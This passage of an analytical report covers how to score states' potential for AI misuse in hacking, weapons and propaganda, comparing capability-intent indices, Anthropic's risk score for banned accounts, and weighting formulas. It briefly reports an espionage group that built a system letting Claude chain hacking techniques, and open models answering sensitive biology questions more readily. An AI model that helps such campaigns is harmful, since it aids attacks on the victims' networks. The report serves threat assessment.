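Analysts should give extra weight to a domestic laboratory when a state goes after well-defended targets. Defenders also use the newest models to find and fix flaws, so an attacker whose model is five months older may look for flaws that no longer exist. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, but a state with early access to the best models could attack during that time. Analysts should add this weight only if the government can plausibly get access to the laboratory's unpublished models,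 because a private company may refuse or may have removed the models' hacking skills.

### CBRN weapons: a private copy matters more than a national laboratory

Weapons programmes have the strongest reason to avoid models hosted by a foreign company, which could discover the programme from its scientists' questions. They have much less need for the newest model. If a programme takes six years and its scientists wait five months for a downloadable model that matches the latest closed one, the wait is about 7 percent of the programme, and they can do laboratory work in the meantime.

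Open-weight models may also refuse less often. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its test does not measure how useful they were. AISI also warns against applying its estimate of the hacking gap to other fields, so open models may be further behind in biology than the four to seven months it estimates for hacking.

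For biological and chemical weapons, an analyst should count chips and AI specialists only up to the level needed to run and adapt a good model privately. Any state with a serious weapons programme can probably reach that level. A private copy of a model adds nothing to a state's nuclear score if the state has no access to fissile material, and radiological weapons don't need advanced AI.

### Influence operations: owning the chatbot people use

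Access to an ordinary model is enough for a state to write and translate propaganda. Defenders can't patch people's minds as they patch software, so a model that is a few months old should persuade about as well as it did when new. Analysts should give computing power and national laboratories almost no weight when assessing influence operations, unless they give the state control of a chatbot that is popular abroad.

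In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were open-weight models built in China. That gives their developers some influence over what foreigners read, because training shapes how a model answers political questions. But the ranking is based on the amount of text processed, much of it probably for software developers, and other companies can run and change these models. A Chinese app with millions of regular users abroad would be much more useful for propaganda, because its owner could change the answers at any time. Analysts should count those users as part of the state's foreign audience, along with its radio listeners abroad.

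## Should a country's intent count as well as its capability?

A country can have every capacity described so far and no wish to use it against anyone. Japan and the Netherlands would score high for nuclear capability, and many countries with excellent biologists have renounced biological weapons. A ranking based on capability alone will place such countries alongside hostile ones. To account for intent, analysts have to measure something that governments hide and combine it with capability, using a formula that can itself reverse the ranking.

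### Multiplying: the National Cyber Power Index

*National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the best-known index to include intent. It scored 30 states on eight objectives that governments pursue through computer networks: monitoring domestic groups, defending the country's own systems, controlling information, collecting foreign intelligence, building up a technology industry, destroying or disabling an adversary's infrastructure, shaping international rules, and making money.

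They used 29 indicators of capability, such as the number of military cyber staff and the number of large technology firms. They rescaled each one so that the lowest state got 0 and the highest got 1, and then averaged the indicators that bear on each objective. They multiplied each average by the state's intent score for the same objective and added up the eight products:

Score = I₁C₁ + I₂C₂ + … + I₈C₈

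C₁ is the state's average capability for the first objective, I₁ is its intent to pursue that objective, and so on up to the eighth.

In *National Cyber Power Index 2020*, Voo, Hemani and colleagues (2020) describe intent as equivalent to a weight, although unlike a normal weight it differs from country to country. They say they took the idea of multiplying capability by intent from older work on threats and national power, including a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer. They assume that a state can fully use its capability in a field only if it fully intends to.

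Suppose one state has a capability of 0.8 and an intent of 0.25 for some objective. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.20. A second state has half the capability, 0.4, but an intent of 0.75, so it scores 0.30 and ranks higher. This ranking is reasonable if the intent scores are right.

### What one exposed attack is worth

The Belfer researchers scored intent from what governments publish and what they do. They asked, for example, whether a state's military documents acknowledge a destructive cyber capability, and whether anyone has publicly blamed the state for an attack that served the objective. In the 2020 edition, attributed attacks made up half of the intent score for objectives such as espionage and sabotage, and a single attack was enough for full marks on that half.

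This rule could produce the two states in the example. Suppose each gets half the available marks for its documents, which gives it an intent score of 0.25. Nobody has ever caught the first state, so its score stays at 0.25. Investigators have traced one attack to the second, which raises its score to 0.75. The first state therefore ranks lower, even though it is more capable.

Voo and colleagues had good reasons for counting attacks. China has denied stealing American trade secrets and officially opposes all cyberattacks, so an index based only on statements would have scored it as harmless. They also assumed that a state with one known operation had probably carried out others. That assumption is plausible, but it makes each state's score depend heavily on how well investigators detect its operations.

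The rest of the intent score depends on openness. A national cyber strategy earns more points if it has a timetable and criteria for success, and loses one if the government has not updated it for five years. Britain came first for intent on four objectives in 2020, largely because it is open about cyber matters. In 2022, Russia ranked fifth for intent to destroy or disable an adversary's infrastructure, behind Britain, Australia, the United States and Israel, even though it had invaded Ukraine that February and was attacking Ukrainian networks at the time. That ranking is not a reliable basis for deciding which power grids need protection from which countries.

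### Vietnam's rise and Russia's missing score

Vietnam rose from 20th overall in 2020 to 8th in 2022. Its capability was steady, but its rank for intent rose from 16th to 3rd. It placed ahead of France even though it had ranked 22nd for capability in 2020, in the bottom third.

Voo and colleagues attribute Vietnam's higher intent to increases in defence, commerce, destructive operations and international rules. Another change probably helped. The 2020 index had only seven objectives, and the 2022 edition added making money, for which just four states recorded any score: China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran. Every other state got zero there. Two of those four were among the biggest climbers, since Iran went from 22nd to 10th. (Iran's capability rank also rose, from 28th to 15th, partly because of the new objective.)

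Russia was not among the four countries scored as hacking for money, although several well-known ransomware gangs reportedly operate from there. Voo and her co-authors call this an anomaly, which they attribute to the Russian government not saying that it hacks for money and to the index not counting its close relationship with criminal groups. Russia still came third overall, so the omission had little effect on its rank. It would matter more in a score for AI misuse. If criminals whom Russia tolerates became twice as effective with AI, Russia's score for this objective would still be zero, because its capability would be multiplied by an intent score of zero.

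Counting every cybercrime gang in Russia as part of the state would be wrong, since some would operate whatever the government wanted. If a score multiplies capability by intent, the decision to include or exclude a gang has a larger effect on the result. Unless the formula allows partial attribution, an analyst who is unsure whether a group works for the state must count all of its activity or none.

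### Secrecy, estimates and repeated indicators

The Belfer researchers acknowledge that states which hide their activities will rank too low, and they suspect this of China, Israel, Iran and North Korea in particular. Israel fell from 11th in 2020 to 19th in the 2022 chart, though no obvious change in Israel explains the drop. The researchers warn that a lower rank doesn't mean a state has become weaker. It usually means more data became public about others.

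Experts at the team's workshops complained that the 2020 index gave a crude attack the same credit as a highly sophisticated one. Voo and her co-authors accept the criticism but see no way to measure the complexity of attacks from public sources. They add that the best operations may never become public, and that a simple attack may be enough to achieve a country's objective.

Where figures were missing, the team estimated them from similar countries or related indicators. They estimated the number of military cyber staff for nine of the 30 states, including Vietnam, Ukraine and North Korea. Estimating Vietnam's staff from countries of similar size and wealth assumes that Vietnam is typical of them, but an analyst would want to find out whether it is. Every indicator that required estimates required one for North Korea. The team's rule was to drop any indicator with real data for fewer than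 21 states, yet it lists estimates of the size of national standards bodies for ten states, which leaves only 20 with real data.

Many indicators count more than once. The 29 indicators fill 64 places across the eight objectives, so the average one counts about twice. In 2020, the number of state-sponsored attacks counted towards capability for five of the seven objectives, while the existence of at least one attack also counted towards intent. An attack that investigators trace to a state can therefore raise both numbers in the multiplication. The team defends the repetition on the grounds that one capability can serve several objectives. That is true, but it gives an indicator more weight for being versatile, whether or not it is important. (A version of the 2020 index that gave every capability equal weight produced much the same ranking.)

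None of the 29 indicators measures AI. Patents and the number of top technology firms may reflect some of a country's AI industry, but no indicator covers computing power, AI researchers or access to models. This is unsurprising, since the index came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

It also measures much besides misuse. Defending a country's own computers and helping to set technical standards count as much as espionage or sabotage. Even under the objective closest to influence operations, a state can score by spreading disinformation abroad or by taking down extremist material, and stronger data protection laws raise its intent score for "controlling and manipulating" information. An analyst of misuse could reuse the method, but should drop several objectives and recalculate the total before using any rank.

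Bruce Schneier, a security expert who gave feedback on a draft of the 2022 edition, had welcomed the first edition as the start of a conversation. In Schneier (2020), *Ranking National Cyber Power*, he wrote that people could and should argue about its criteria and method. Its authors publish enough detail for readers to do so, whereas most judgements about intent are published with too little detail to be examined this way.

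### Tiers in words: the IISS

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, assessed 15 states in *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), mainly in words rather than with a formula, and sorted them into three tiers. Tier-one states have world-leading strengths in every category, and tier-two states have them in some. Tier-three states have strengths or potential strengths in some categories but serious weaknesses in others.

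Breaking Defense's *US 'Retains Clear Superiority' In Cyber; China Rising* (2021) lists the seven categories as strategy and doctrine, governance and command, cyber intelligence, dependence on digital technology and the power it gives, security and resilience, leadership in world cyber affairs, and offensive capability. Strategy comes closest to intent, but no one uses it as a multiplier. The United States was the only state in tier one, and each of the other tiers had seven. A second volume covered ten more states and placed none in tier one, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter.

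| State | Belfer rank, 2022 | IISS tier, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 |
| Russia | 3 | 2 |
| Vietnam | 8 | 3 |
| Iran | 10 | 3 |
| Canada | 13 | 2 |
| North Korea | 14 | 3 |
| Israel | 19 | 2 |

The two methods give similar rankings for the top states but different ones for the middle. The Belfer index ranks Vietnam and Iran above Canada and Israel, while the IISS puts Vietnam and Iran a tier below the other two. Intent explains much of this difference. The IISS analysts thought Iran lacked the resources, talent and infrastructure for sophisticated attacks, though it had used simpler ones widely and with some success. In the Belfer index, wide use of cyberattacks raises a state's scores for both intent and capability.

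By describing capability in words, the IISS analysts can also credit a state with ability it has not shown. They judged that American offensive capability was probably the most developed in the world, although its full potential was "largely undemonstrated". A count of attributed attacks would miss that potential. But readers cannot recalculate the analysts' judgement, so they have to trust it. OODA Loop's *Don’t Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* objects that the assumptions behind the tiers are not spelled out, and that the operations outsiders have observed don't reveal everything a state can do.

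The tiers are also a poor guide to misuse because they count defence as well as offence. A state needs strength in all seven categories to reach the top tier, and weak defences held back China and Russia despite their excellent offensive capability, according to National Technology's *UK ‘second tier’ cyberpower*. Weak defences reduce China's overall power, but they don't protect the companies its hackers break into.

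Nick Beecroft (2021), replying to the IISS in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China’s Cyber Capabilities*, shows what readers miss when a ranking leaves out intent. He warns Western governments not to relax just because China is in tier two, since its leaders are following a long-term strategy. He is mainly adding information about the Chinese government's aims rather than disputing its present capability. A report can describe those aims in its text but not in a tier. The IISS analysts also thought China was the state best placed to join the United States in tier one.

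### Adding: Anthropic's score for attackers

Anthropic chose a different formula when it began scoring people who misuse its Claude models for hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the AI Risk Enablement Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three parts: the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact.

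Guru and her co-authors scored 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they matched the recorded activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations in all. The average score was 46.8. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. The researchers think better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more attackers ask for help operating inside networks they had already entered.

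That kind of request was the best sign of a high score. Only 54 of the accounts used AI to move from machine to machine within a network, and their average score was 56.4. The number of techniques an attacker used was a much weaker sign. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built a system that let Claude chain techniques together.

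Skill was also only weakly correlated with the total of the other parts of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation in that total. Dropping skill from the score left the top six accounts in the same order and barely changed the ranking of the rest.

If that holds for attackers in general, a score for AI misuse should give less weight to skill than analysts usually do. But the true correlation could be stronger than the sample shows. Anthropic can study only the accounts it catches, and the most skilled attackers may be the best at staying hidden. The researchers also kept only accounts with enough recorded detail. If unskilled users usually get noticed only when they ask for something very harmful, those in the sample will look more dangerous than unskilled users are in general. Both effects would lower the correlation in the sample.

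Security specialists often calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues add instead because they wanted to know which cases deserve attention, and they give two examples where a zero total would mislead them.

A beginner experimenting with a coding tool might accidentally produce an exploit that can spread by itself. The beginner has no harmful intent, but Anthropic would certainly want to know. Someone else, with clear criminal intent, might build working malware but not yet use it, so there is no victim and no impact. Suppose the score has three equally weighted parts, each running from 0 to 1, and the second person scores 0.9 for threat, 0.8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying the parts gives 0, but averaging them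 gives 0.57, which is high enough for someone to look at the case before the malware is used. The researchers acknowledge that when the parts are added, the score no longer measures how likely an attack is to succeed.

The score ranks attackers, and using it to rank countries is not simple. Suppose investigators find ten groups in one country, one scoring 100 and the others 20, and ten in another country that all score 40. The first country has the lower average, 28 against 40, but it has the only group capable of a campaign like GTG-1002's. Adding up the scores instead would inflate the totals for countries where Anthropic has many customers. All the accounts also come from one company, so a state whose hackers use Chinese models or their own would hardly appear.

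### When a zero is really a zero

Much of the disagreement over whether to multiply or add scores for intent and capability is about how to treat a zero. A country without fissile material or any way to produce it has no nuclear capability, however strong its intent, and multiplying correctly gives it a score of zero. Adding would give a country with full intent and no capability the same score as one with full capability and no intent, so a reader would learn very little about either country from the score.

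Russia's zero for making money is different because the researchers left out activity they knew about. Other zeros mean that nobody has caught the state yet, and multiplying by them treats missing evidence as evidence that there is no threat. Anthropic's analysts usually see an attacker's work before its effects, so many of their zeros reflected missing evidence, and they were right to add scores rather than multiply them.

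A compromise is to multiply capability by intent but give intent a minimum value, so that a state that seems peaceful loses only part of its score. The table applies four rules to the two states from the earlier example.

| Rule | State A (capability 0.8, intent 0.25) | State B (capability 0.4, intent 0.75) | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | 0.80 | 0.40 | A |
| Multiply | 0.20 | 0.30 | B |
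| Average the two | 0.525 | 0.575 | B |
| Multiply, counting intent as at least 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | A |

A floor of 0.5 returns state A to the top of the ranking. The result depends on where the floor is set, and there is no obvious way to choose it. But an analyst who uses a floor has to state openly how far a state's score can fall when it shows little sign of hostile intent.

Whether the analyst multiplies capability by intent or averages the two also changes how much AI seems to matter. Suppose AI adds 0.1 to each state's capability. If the analyst multiplies, state A's score rises by 0.025 and state B's by 0.075, so the same uplift counts three times as much for the more willing state. If the analyst averages, both scores rise by 0.05. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous mainly because it helps hostile states with few resources is in effect multiplying. That belief can be correct,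 but it depends as much on the intent scores as on what is known about AI.

Multiplying intent by capability makes most sense when estimating what will happen soon. If intent is the chance that a state will attempt a certain kind of attack this year, and capability is the chance that its attempt will succeed, the product is the chance of a successful attack. Murray and colleagues' risk model, which multiplies attempts by their success rate, works similarly. But the Belfer intent score is a share of the marks available on a questionnaire, not a probability, so a state that scores 0.75 isn't three times as likely to attack as one that scores 0.25.

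Capability and intent also overlap. Governments build what they intend to use, so a state's capability partly reflects its intent. In the Belfer index, an established military cyber command counts as capability, and the command's acknowledgement that it can destroy things counts as intent. Multiplying the two scores therefore gives some countries credit twice for a single decision.

### How fast can intent change?

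Belfer's intent scores change quickly. Besides Vietnam's jump, Ukraine rose from 21st to 6th for intent between the two editions. War gives a country good reason to care more about cyber defence, intelligence and attack, so some of Ukraine's rise may reflect a real change in intent.

Other movements in the rankings almost certainly do not reflect changes in intent. Russia ranked first for intent to monitor domestic groups in 2020 but 16th in the 2022 chart, while Iran rose from second-last to fourth. These rankings moved because the sources and questions changed, not because Russia's government lost interest in watching its own citizens or Iran's suddenly became interested. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how fast governments change their minds, though they do show how unstable a measure of intent can be.

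Past cases suggest that a country's intent can stay the same for decades and then change within months. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in 1967, when the Shah was an ally, but the 1979 revolution made the two countries enemies. Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya sought nuclear weapons for decades, then announced in December 2003, after about nine months of secret talks, that it would abandon the effort. Official statements of intent can also mislead. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme.

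Nuclear capability changes much more slowly than intent, since even the successful projects that Hymans counted took years. A planner whose own defences take ten years to build should therefore care more about what another state will be able to do than about what it wants today. If a government has a 10 percent chance of reversing its position each year, the chance that it hasn't done so is 59 percent after five years and 35 percent after ten. An intent score from this year is therefore of little use for a decision about 2036, though it is useful for decisions this year.

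AI may weaken this argument for cyberattacks and influence operations. If a government can rent in a day what used to take years of recruiting and training, outsiders can infer less from its present capability and more from its intent. A government that decided to target a neighbour with propaganda could have thousands of articles within days, although it would still need an audience. The same is true of simple hacking, but not of the kind of access that GTG-20006 had to hotel networks. AI has not made nuclear weapons similarly quick to acquire, because it doesn't supply fissile material.

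The evidence of intent also differs between the threat vectors. States hack and spread propaganda routinely, and investigators catch them often enough to show who their targets are. Analysts can fairly estimate what a state will do next from its recent operations, if they allow for states that are good at hiding. There is no such record for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because governments use them rarely or never and keep their programmes secret. US intelligence agencies can often say only that a state "probably" retains some ability. Any intent score for these weapons would be close to a guess, and multiplying a carefully researched capability score by it would make the result less reliable.

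It therefore seems best to publish the two scores side by side and let users who need a forecast multiply them. Voo and colleagues similarly advise policymakers to look at capability and intent separately as well as at the overall score, and their 2020 edition charts states by both measures. South Korea appears among the states with higher capability and lower intent, and Iran among those with lower capability and higher intent. A single total could easily rank two such countries next to each other.

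Averaging over all seven objectives also weakens the chart. Russia falls among the lower-capability states, although it ranked first for the capability to destroy or disable an adversary's infrastructure. An analyst of AI misuse would need a separate chart for each threat vector, and ideally for each target, since Russia's intentions towards Ukraine differ from its intentions towards Brazil. Each intent score should carry a date and a note of what would change it. For example, an analyst who gives South Korea a low score for nuclear intent should watch the American security guarantee more closely than any strategy document.

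## How do arguments about importance become numerical weights?

An analyst who believes that trained operators matter more than computing power still has to decide how much more. Critics direct most of their objections at that decision, but less visible choices, such as how to put a headcount and a number of chips on the same scale, can change a ranking just as easily.

### From raw data to a common scale

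The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote it with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Four of its ten steps affect a country's score most: choosing indicators, rescaling them, weighting and combining them, and testing how much the result depends on those choices.

The OECD advises index builders to define what they want to measure before looking at what data exist, and not to mix inputs with outputs. In a score for cyberattacks, trained operators are an input and past attacks are an output. Adding them together counts an active force twice, once for its operators and again for their attacks, so it can score higher than an inactive force that is just as able to attack.

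The OECD recommends dividing size-related figures by a measure such as population, so that small and large countries can be compared fairly. This suits an index of development but would usually be a mistake in a threat score, because a power company has to defend itself against all of a country's hackers, however many citizens the country has.

Gaps in the data are a worse problem. Most methods of filling them assume that the missing figures resemble the known ones, once the analyst allows for other facts about the country. This assumption fails when governments hide their strongest programmes, just as it does when high earners are less likely to report their income. No statistical test can detect the problem, and estimates based on similar countries will tend to be too low for the states that hide the most.

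The most common way to rescale an indicator is the min-max method:

rescaled score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

In a sample of countries where the smallest force has no trained operators and the largest has 10,000, min-max scaling gives a state with 3,000 operators a score of 0.3 and a state with 6,000 a score of 0.6. The method is simple, but one extreme country can push the scores of all the others into a narrow range. The method can also exaggerate trivial differences. If every state has between 80 and 90 percent of the best available access to AI models, the state at 80 scores 0 and the state at 90 scores 1.

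Analysts can also build an argument about importance into the scale they choose. The United Nations' 2001 Technology Achievement Index puts telephones and electricity on a logarithmic scale because they matter most at an early stage of development. If analysts counted laboratories on such a scale, going from one to ten would add as much to a state's score as going from ten to a hundred. That would fit the view that a state needs some laboratories to make biological weapons but gains little from having many.

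### Where the weights come from

| Method | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Every indicator counts the same | Nobody has good grounds for a difference |
| Dividing 100 points | Experts share out points among the indicators, and the analyst averages them | Experts can judge the whole field and agree on what the points mean |
| Pairwise comparison | Experts judge which of two indicators matters more, on a scale from 1 to 9 | Judgements about separate pairs fit together |
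| Factor analysis | A statistical model groups indicators that vary together and derives weights from the variation they explain | Variation across countries reflects importance |
| Benefit of the doubt | Each country gets the weights that put it in the best position | A country's strengths reveal its priorities |

Equal weights are the most common choice. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index, for example, is a simple average of scores for digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and legal frameworks. But an analyst who counts every indicator equally still gives more weight to areas with more indicators, perhaps without noticing. If three indicators measure staff and one measures data, staff makes up 75 percent of the score.

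Asking experts to divide 100 points among indicators brings in knowledge that no dataset contains. The OECD considers this method best for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people lose track of larger sets. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever seems urgent. An expert alarmed by the latest AI models might give AI half the points because governments have neglected it, while believing that skilled staff contribute more to what a state can do.

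The choice of experts also affects the weights. The OECD wants people who know the whole field, so biodiversity experts rather than ornithologists should weight a biodiversity index, for example. Such people are hard to find in AI misuse. In a hypothetical panel that divides 100 points between AI and trained operators, each AI researcher gives AI 60 points and each former military hacker gives it 20. With five of each, AI's average weight is 0.40, which no panelist chose. With eight AI researchers and two hackers, it is 0.52.

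Pairwise comparison reveals inconsistent judgements. Someone who considers operators three times as important as AI, and AI twice as important as servers, should consider operators six times as important as servers. Eight indicators require 28 comparisons. Seven would be enough to calculate the weights, and the other 21 show how consistent a person's judgements are, although consistent judgements can still be wrong.

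Factor analysis sets weights without relying on anyone's opinion, but it gives little weight to an indicator that varies independently of the others, even if that indicator measures the one capacity a weapons programme cannot do without. The same objection applies to the statistical weights in Smith and Spaniel's nuclear measure.

Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting, when applied to attackers, gives each state the weights that make it look most dangerous relative to the others. This might suit a planner who wants to avoid underestimating any state, though it also produces many ties.

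The OECD applied all five methods to the same technology data for 23 countries.

| Method | South Korea's rank | Netherlands' rank | Norway's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Factor analysis | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Benefit of the doubt | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Dividing 100 points | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 11 | 16 |

Finland came first, or tied for first, under every method. South Korea rose to second under pairwise comparison because the experts gave technology exports and university enrolment in science and engineering more than 20 percent of the weight each. A change of method has little effect on the rank of a country that is strong in everything, but most disputes about AI misuse concern countries with uneven profiles, such as those with many chips and few hackers.

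### A weight is a rate of exchange

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) explains that in a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one indicator substitutes for the other. If AI has a weight of 0.6 and operators have 0.4, a state that loses 0.1 on AI can make up for it by gaining 0.15 on operators (0.1 × 0.6 / 0.4), which is 1,500 people on the scale from 0 to 10,000 operators. Experts who divide 100 points among indicators usually think they are stating how important each one is, not setting this rate.

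An expert who calls AI one and a half times as important as operators may never have considered whether 1,500 operators could replace a given amount of AI. Analysts would do better to ask about such trade-offs directly. Conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, comes close to this. Experts rank imaginary countries with different mixes of capacities, and the analyst uses the rankings to work out how much of one capacity makes up for less of another. But the method needs many respondents, and few people know enough about state hacking to answer.

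Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's importance separately from its weight, by asking how much less countries' total scores would vary, on average, if that indicator were held fixed. In their example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are unrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the others have a variance of 1 each, publications account for 78 percent of the variation in the total and the others for 11 percent each. (The paper prints 1.6 percent for the others, but its own formula gives one ninth.) Professors who want a good score should therefore focus on publishing, even though the dean intended the three to count equally.

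Putting all three on a scale with the same variance solves that problem, but correlations between them can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, holding teaching constant would remove 66 percent of the variation in the total, while holding publications constant would remove only 23 percent. Teaching has almost three times the influence of publications at the same weight, because people who score well in teaching tend to score well in administration too.

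The same thing would happen in a cyber score with equal weights for computing power, AI researchers and trained operators. Rich countries tend to have both computing power and researchers, so those two indicators would largely determine the ranking. A poor state with excellent operators would rank low even if the analyst considered operators as important as computing power or researchers.

In real indices, an indicator's weight can differ from its actual influence on the scores. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11 percent for school enrolment to 33 percent each for life expectancy and income. Yet fixing any of the four indicators would have removed about 80 percent of the variation in scores, because all four were strongly correlated. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". They also looked for weights that would give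 each indicator its stated importance, but for four of the five indices they tried, some weights would have had to be negative, so that a country lost points for doing better on those indicators.

If two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets both their weights. An analyst can correct this by dropping one indicator or reducing the weight of both, but the OECD warns against relying on correlation alone to decide. In one of its examples, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website have a correlation of 0.88, yet they may measure different things. Counts of operators and attack servers are probably correlated because the same governments pay for both. An analyst who drops the server count can no longer identify the unusual state that has operators but no servers.

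A capacity can also be necessary without being important in this statistical sense. An analyst can, without contradiction, call access to a capable model essential and give it almost no role in telling countries apart, because nearly every state has it.

### Which formula fits which argument?

State A scores 0.9 on AI and 0.3 on skilled operators. State B scores 0.5 on AI and 0.6 on operators.

| Formula | State A | State B | Leader |
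|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Sum, AI weight of 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.56 | B |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.52 | 0.55 | B |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |

In a weighted sum, where w is the weight of AI, A leads if

0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.6(1 − w)

This simplifies to 0.7w > 0.3, so A ranks first if AI's weight is above 3/7, or about 0.43. The imaginary panel with five AI researchers and five hackers therefore ranks B first, and the panel with eight AI researchers ranks A first.

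Adding up the scores for each capacity is right if capacities substitute for each other at a constant rate. People who expect AI to replace skilled hackers believe roughly this, since a state short of hackers could buy more AI instead. But with equal weights, a sum gives a state with perfect AI and no operators the same score, 0.5, as a state with half of each. GTG-1002, the Chinese group that used Claude for espionage, still needed people to notice when the model reported passwords that did not work, so AI probably can't replace all of a state's operators.

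With equal weights, the geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. It lets a high score partly offset a low one but penalises uneven scores. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with another that scores 6 on all four indicators. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's low scores from 1 to 2 would increase its geometric mean by 19 percent, while an extra point would increase the second country's by only 4 percent. The geometric mean suits the view that AI multiplies what skilled people can do. In the example, A would need an AI weight above about 0.54 to lead under a geometric mean, so for any weight between 0.43 and 0.54, which country comes first depends only on the formula.

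Scoring a state by its lowest capacity is right when that capacity is a bottleneck. A state without fissile material gets no closer to a bomb by hiring engineers. Clancy and Naugle describe a similar limit on AI capacity, where a country with plenty of AI chips stops gaining from them once it runs short of electricity or water for its data centres.

The choice of formula also decides in advance who gains from AI. If both states gain 0.1 on AI, their totals rise as follows.

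| Formula, equal weights | State A's gain | State B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.10 |

An analyst who scores a state by its lowest capacity assumes that better AI doesn't help a state held back by a lack of operators, so the score can't be evidence for that assumption.

Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, use a formula that covers the ground between a sum and a minimum, called the Choquet integral. For two equally important capacities that need each other, it reduces to

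score = (1 − c) × average + c × minimum

The parameter c ranges from 0, where each capacity contributes independently, to 1, where the scarcer one sets the limit. With equal weights, state A scores 0.60 − 0.30c and state B scores 0.55 − 0.05c, so B scores higher when c is above 0.2. An analyst who thinks AI and operators depend on each other even moderately would therefore rank B first.

Most arguments about misuse need more than one formula. A state can own computing power, rent it or steal it, so an analyst could add those up and then take a geometric mean of the total and the state's operators. For influence operations, the analyst can measure reach by adding a state's own broadcasters to the foreign outlets that repeat its stories. The analyst should then multiply reach by persuasive content, because content has no effect without an audience.

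Each formula also works only with certain scales. The minimum compares an AI score directly with an operator score, which makes sense only if 0.5 means the same on both, for example half of what a major operation requires. The geometric mean makes sense only if a score of zero means the state has none of that capacity. Min-max scaling gives a zero to whichever state has the fewest operators, even if it has 50 good ones, and that would reduce the state's whole score to zero.

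With a weighted sum, adding a country to the sample can reverse the order of two others. If a country with 20,000 operators joins, A's score for operators falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and B's from 0.6 to 0.3. With an AI weight of 0.4, B's lead of 0.56 to 0.54 becomes a lead for A of 0.45 to 0.38. Under an equally weighted geometric mean, B still leads, because halving every operator score lowers both countries' means in the same proportion.

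### How stable are AI country rankings?

Campello and colleagues tested these choices on the Global AI Index, the best-known ranking of countries' AI capacity, though nobody can test them on an index of AI misuse. The ranking, from the British news company Tortoise Media, covered 62 countries in 2023 and added up seven weighted scores. Research had a weight of 26 percent, commercial ventures 24, talent 15, development 14, infrastructure 11, operating environment 6 and government strategy 4. Tortoise gave indicators less weight where data were incomplete, which is sensible if the aim is a reliable score but favours whatever is easy to count.

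Tortoise gave 64 percent of the total weight to research, commercial ventures and development, which were closely correlated, with coefficients between 0.83 and 0.86. Most of the weight therefore went to indicators that largely repeat each other.

The researchers then drew weights at random many times and built a consensus ranking from the results. The United States and China stayed first and second, but Britain fell from fourth to seventh and South Korea rose from sixth to fourth. In a second test, they again drew random weights but kept Tortoise's order of importance. Britain stayed fourth, while South Korea dropped to ninth. Britain's rank therefore depends on the belief that research and commerce matter most, but hardly at all on the exact percentages.

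Small changes in the weights could alter some ranks. Moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure was enough to swap Canada and South Korea, which were in fifth and sixth place. Over the full list, the consensus ranking based on random weights reversed the order of about 30 percent of all pairs of countries.

Campello and colleagues conclude that their rankings are more robust than Tortoise's because theirs are closer to the simulated rankings. This closeness is almost guaranteed, since they built each consensus ranking from those simulations. A ranking that represents the average of many arbitrary weightings is stable, but nobody has shown that it measures AI capacity better.

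They used correlations to decide whether the Choquet integral should treat two capacities as redundant or as both needed, which would be a serious problem in a misuse score. All 21 pairs of scores in the Global AI Index were positively correlated, so the formula treated the pairs as redundant and never used the minimum of the two scores. But correlations across countries show which capacities tend to occur together and don't show how the capacities work in an operation. If the states with the best AI also had the most operators, this method would treat operators as partly redundant, even if every attack needed both. Analysts have to judge whether capacities are redundant from cases and from people who know the work.

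The choice of indicators can matter even more than the weights. India came third in Stanford University's ranking, according to Business Standard's *India placed third in global AI vibrancy index after US, China* (2026). According to Taiwan News, it is missing from the top ten of a recent Global AI Index, now published by The Observer, which ranks 93 countries on 108 indicators. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) puts China first and the United States tenth. It ranks countries by the strength of the AI economy they are building, including the use of AI in factories, ports and power systems, rather than by their AI capability.

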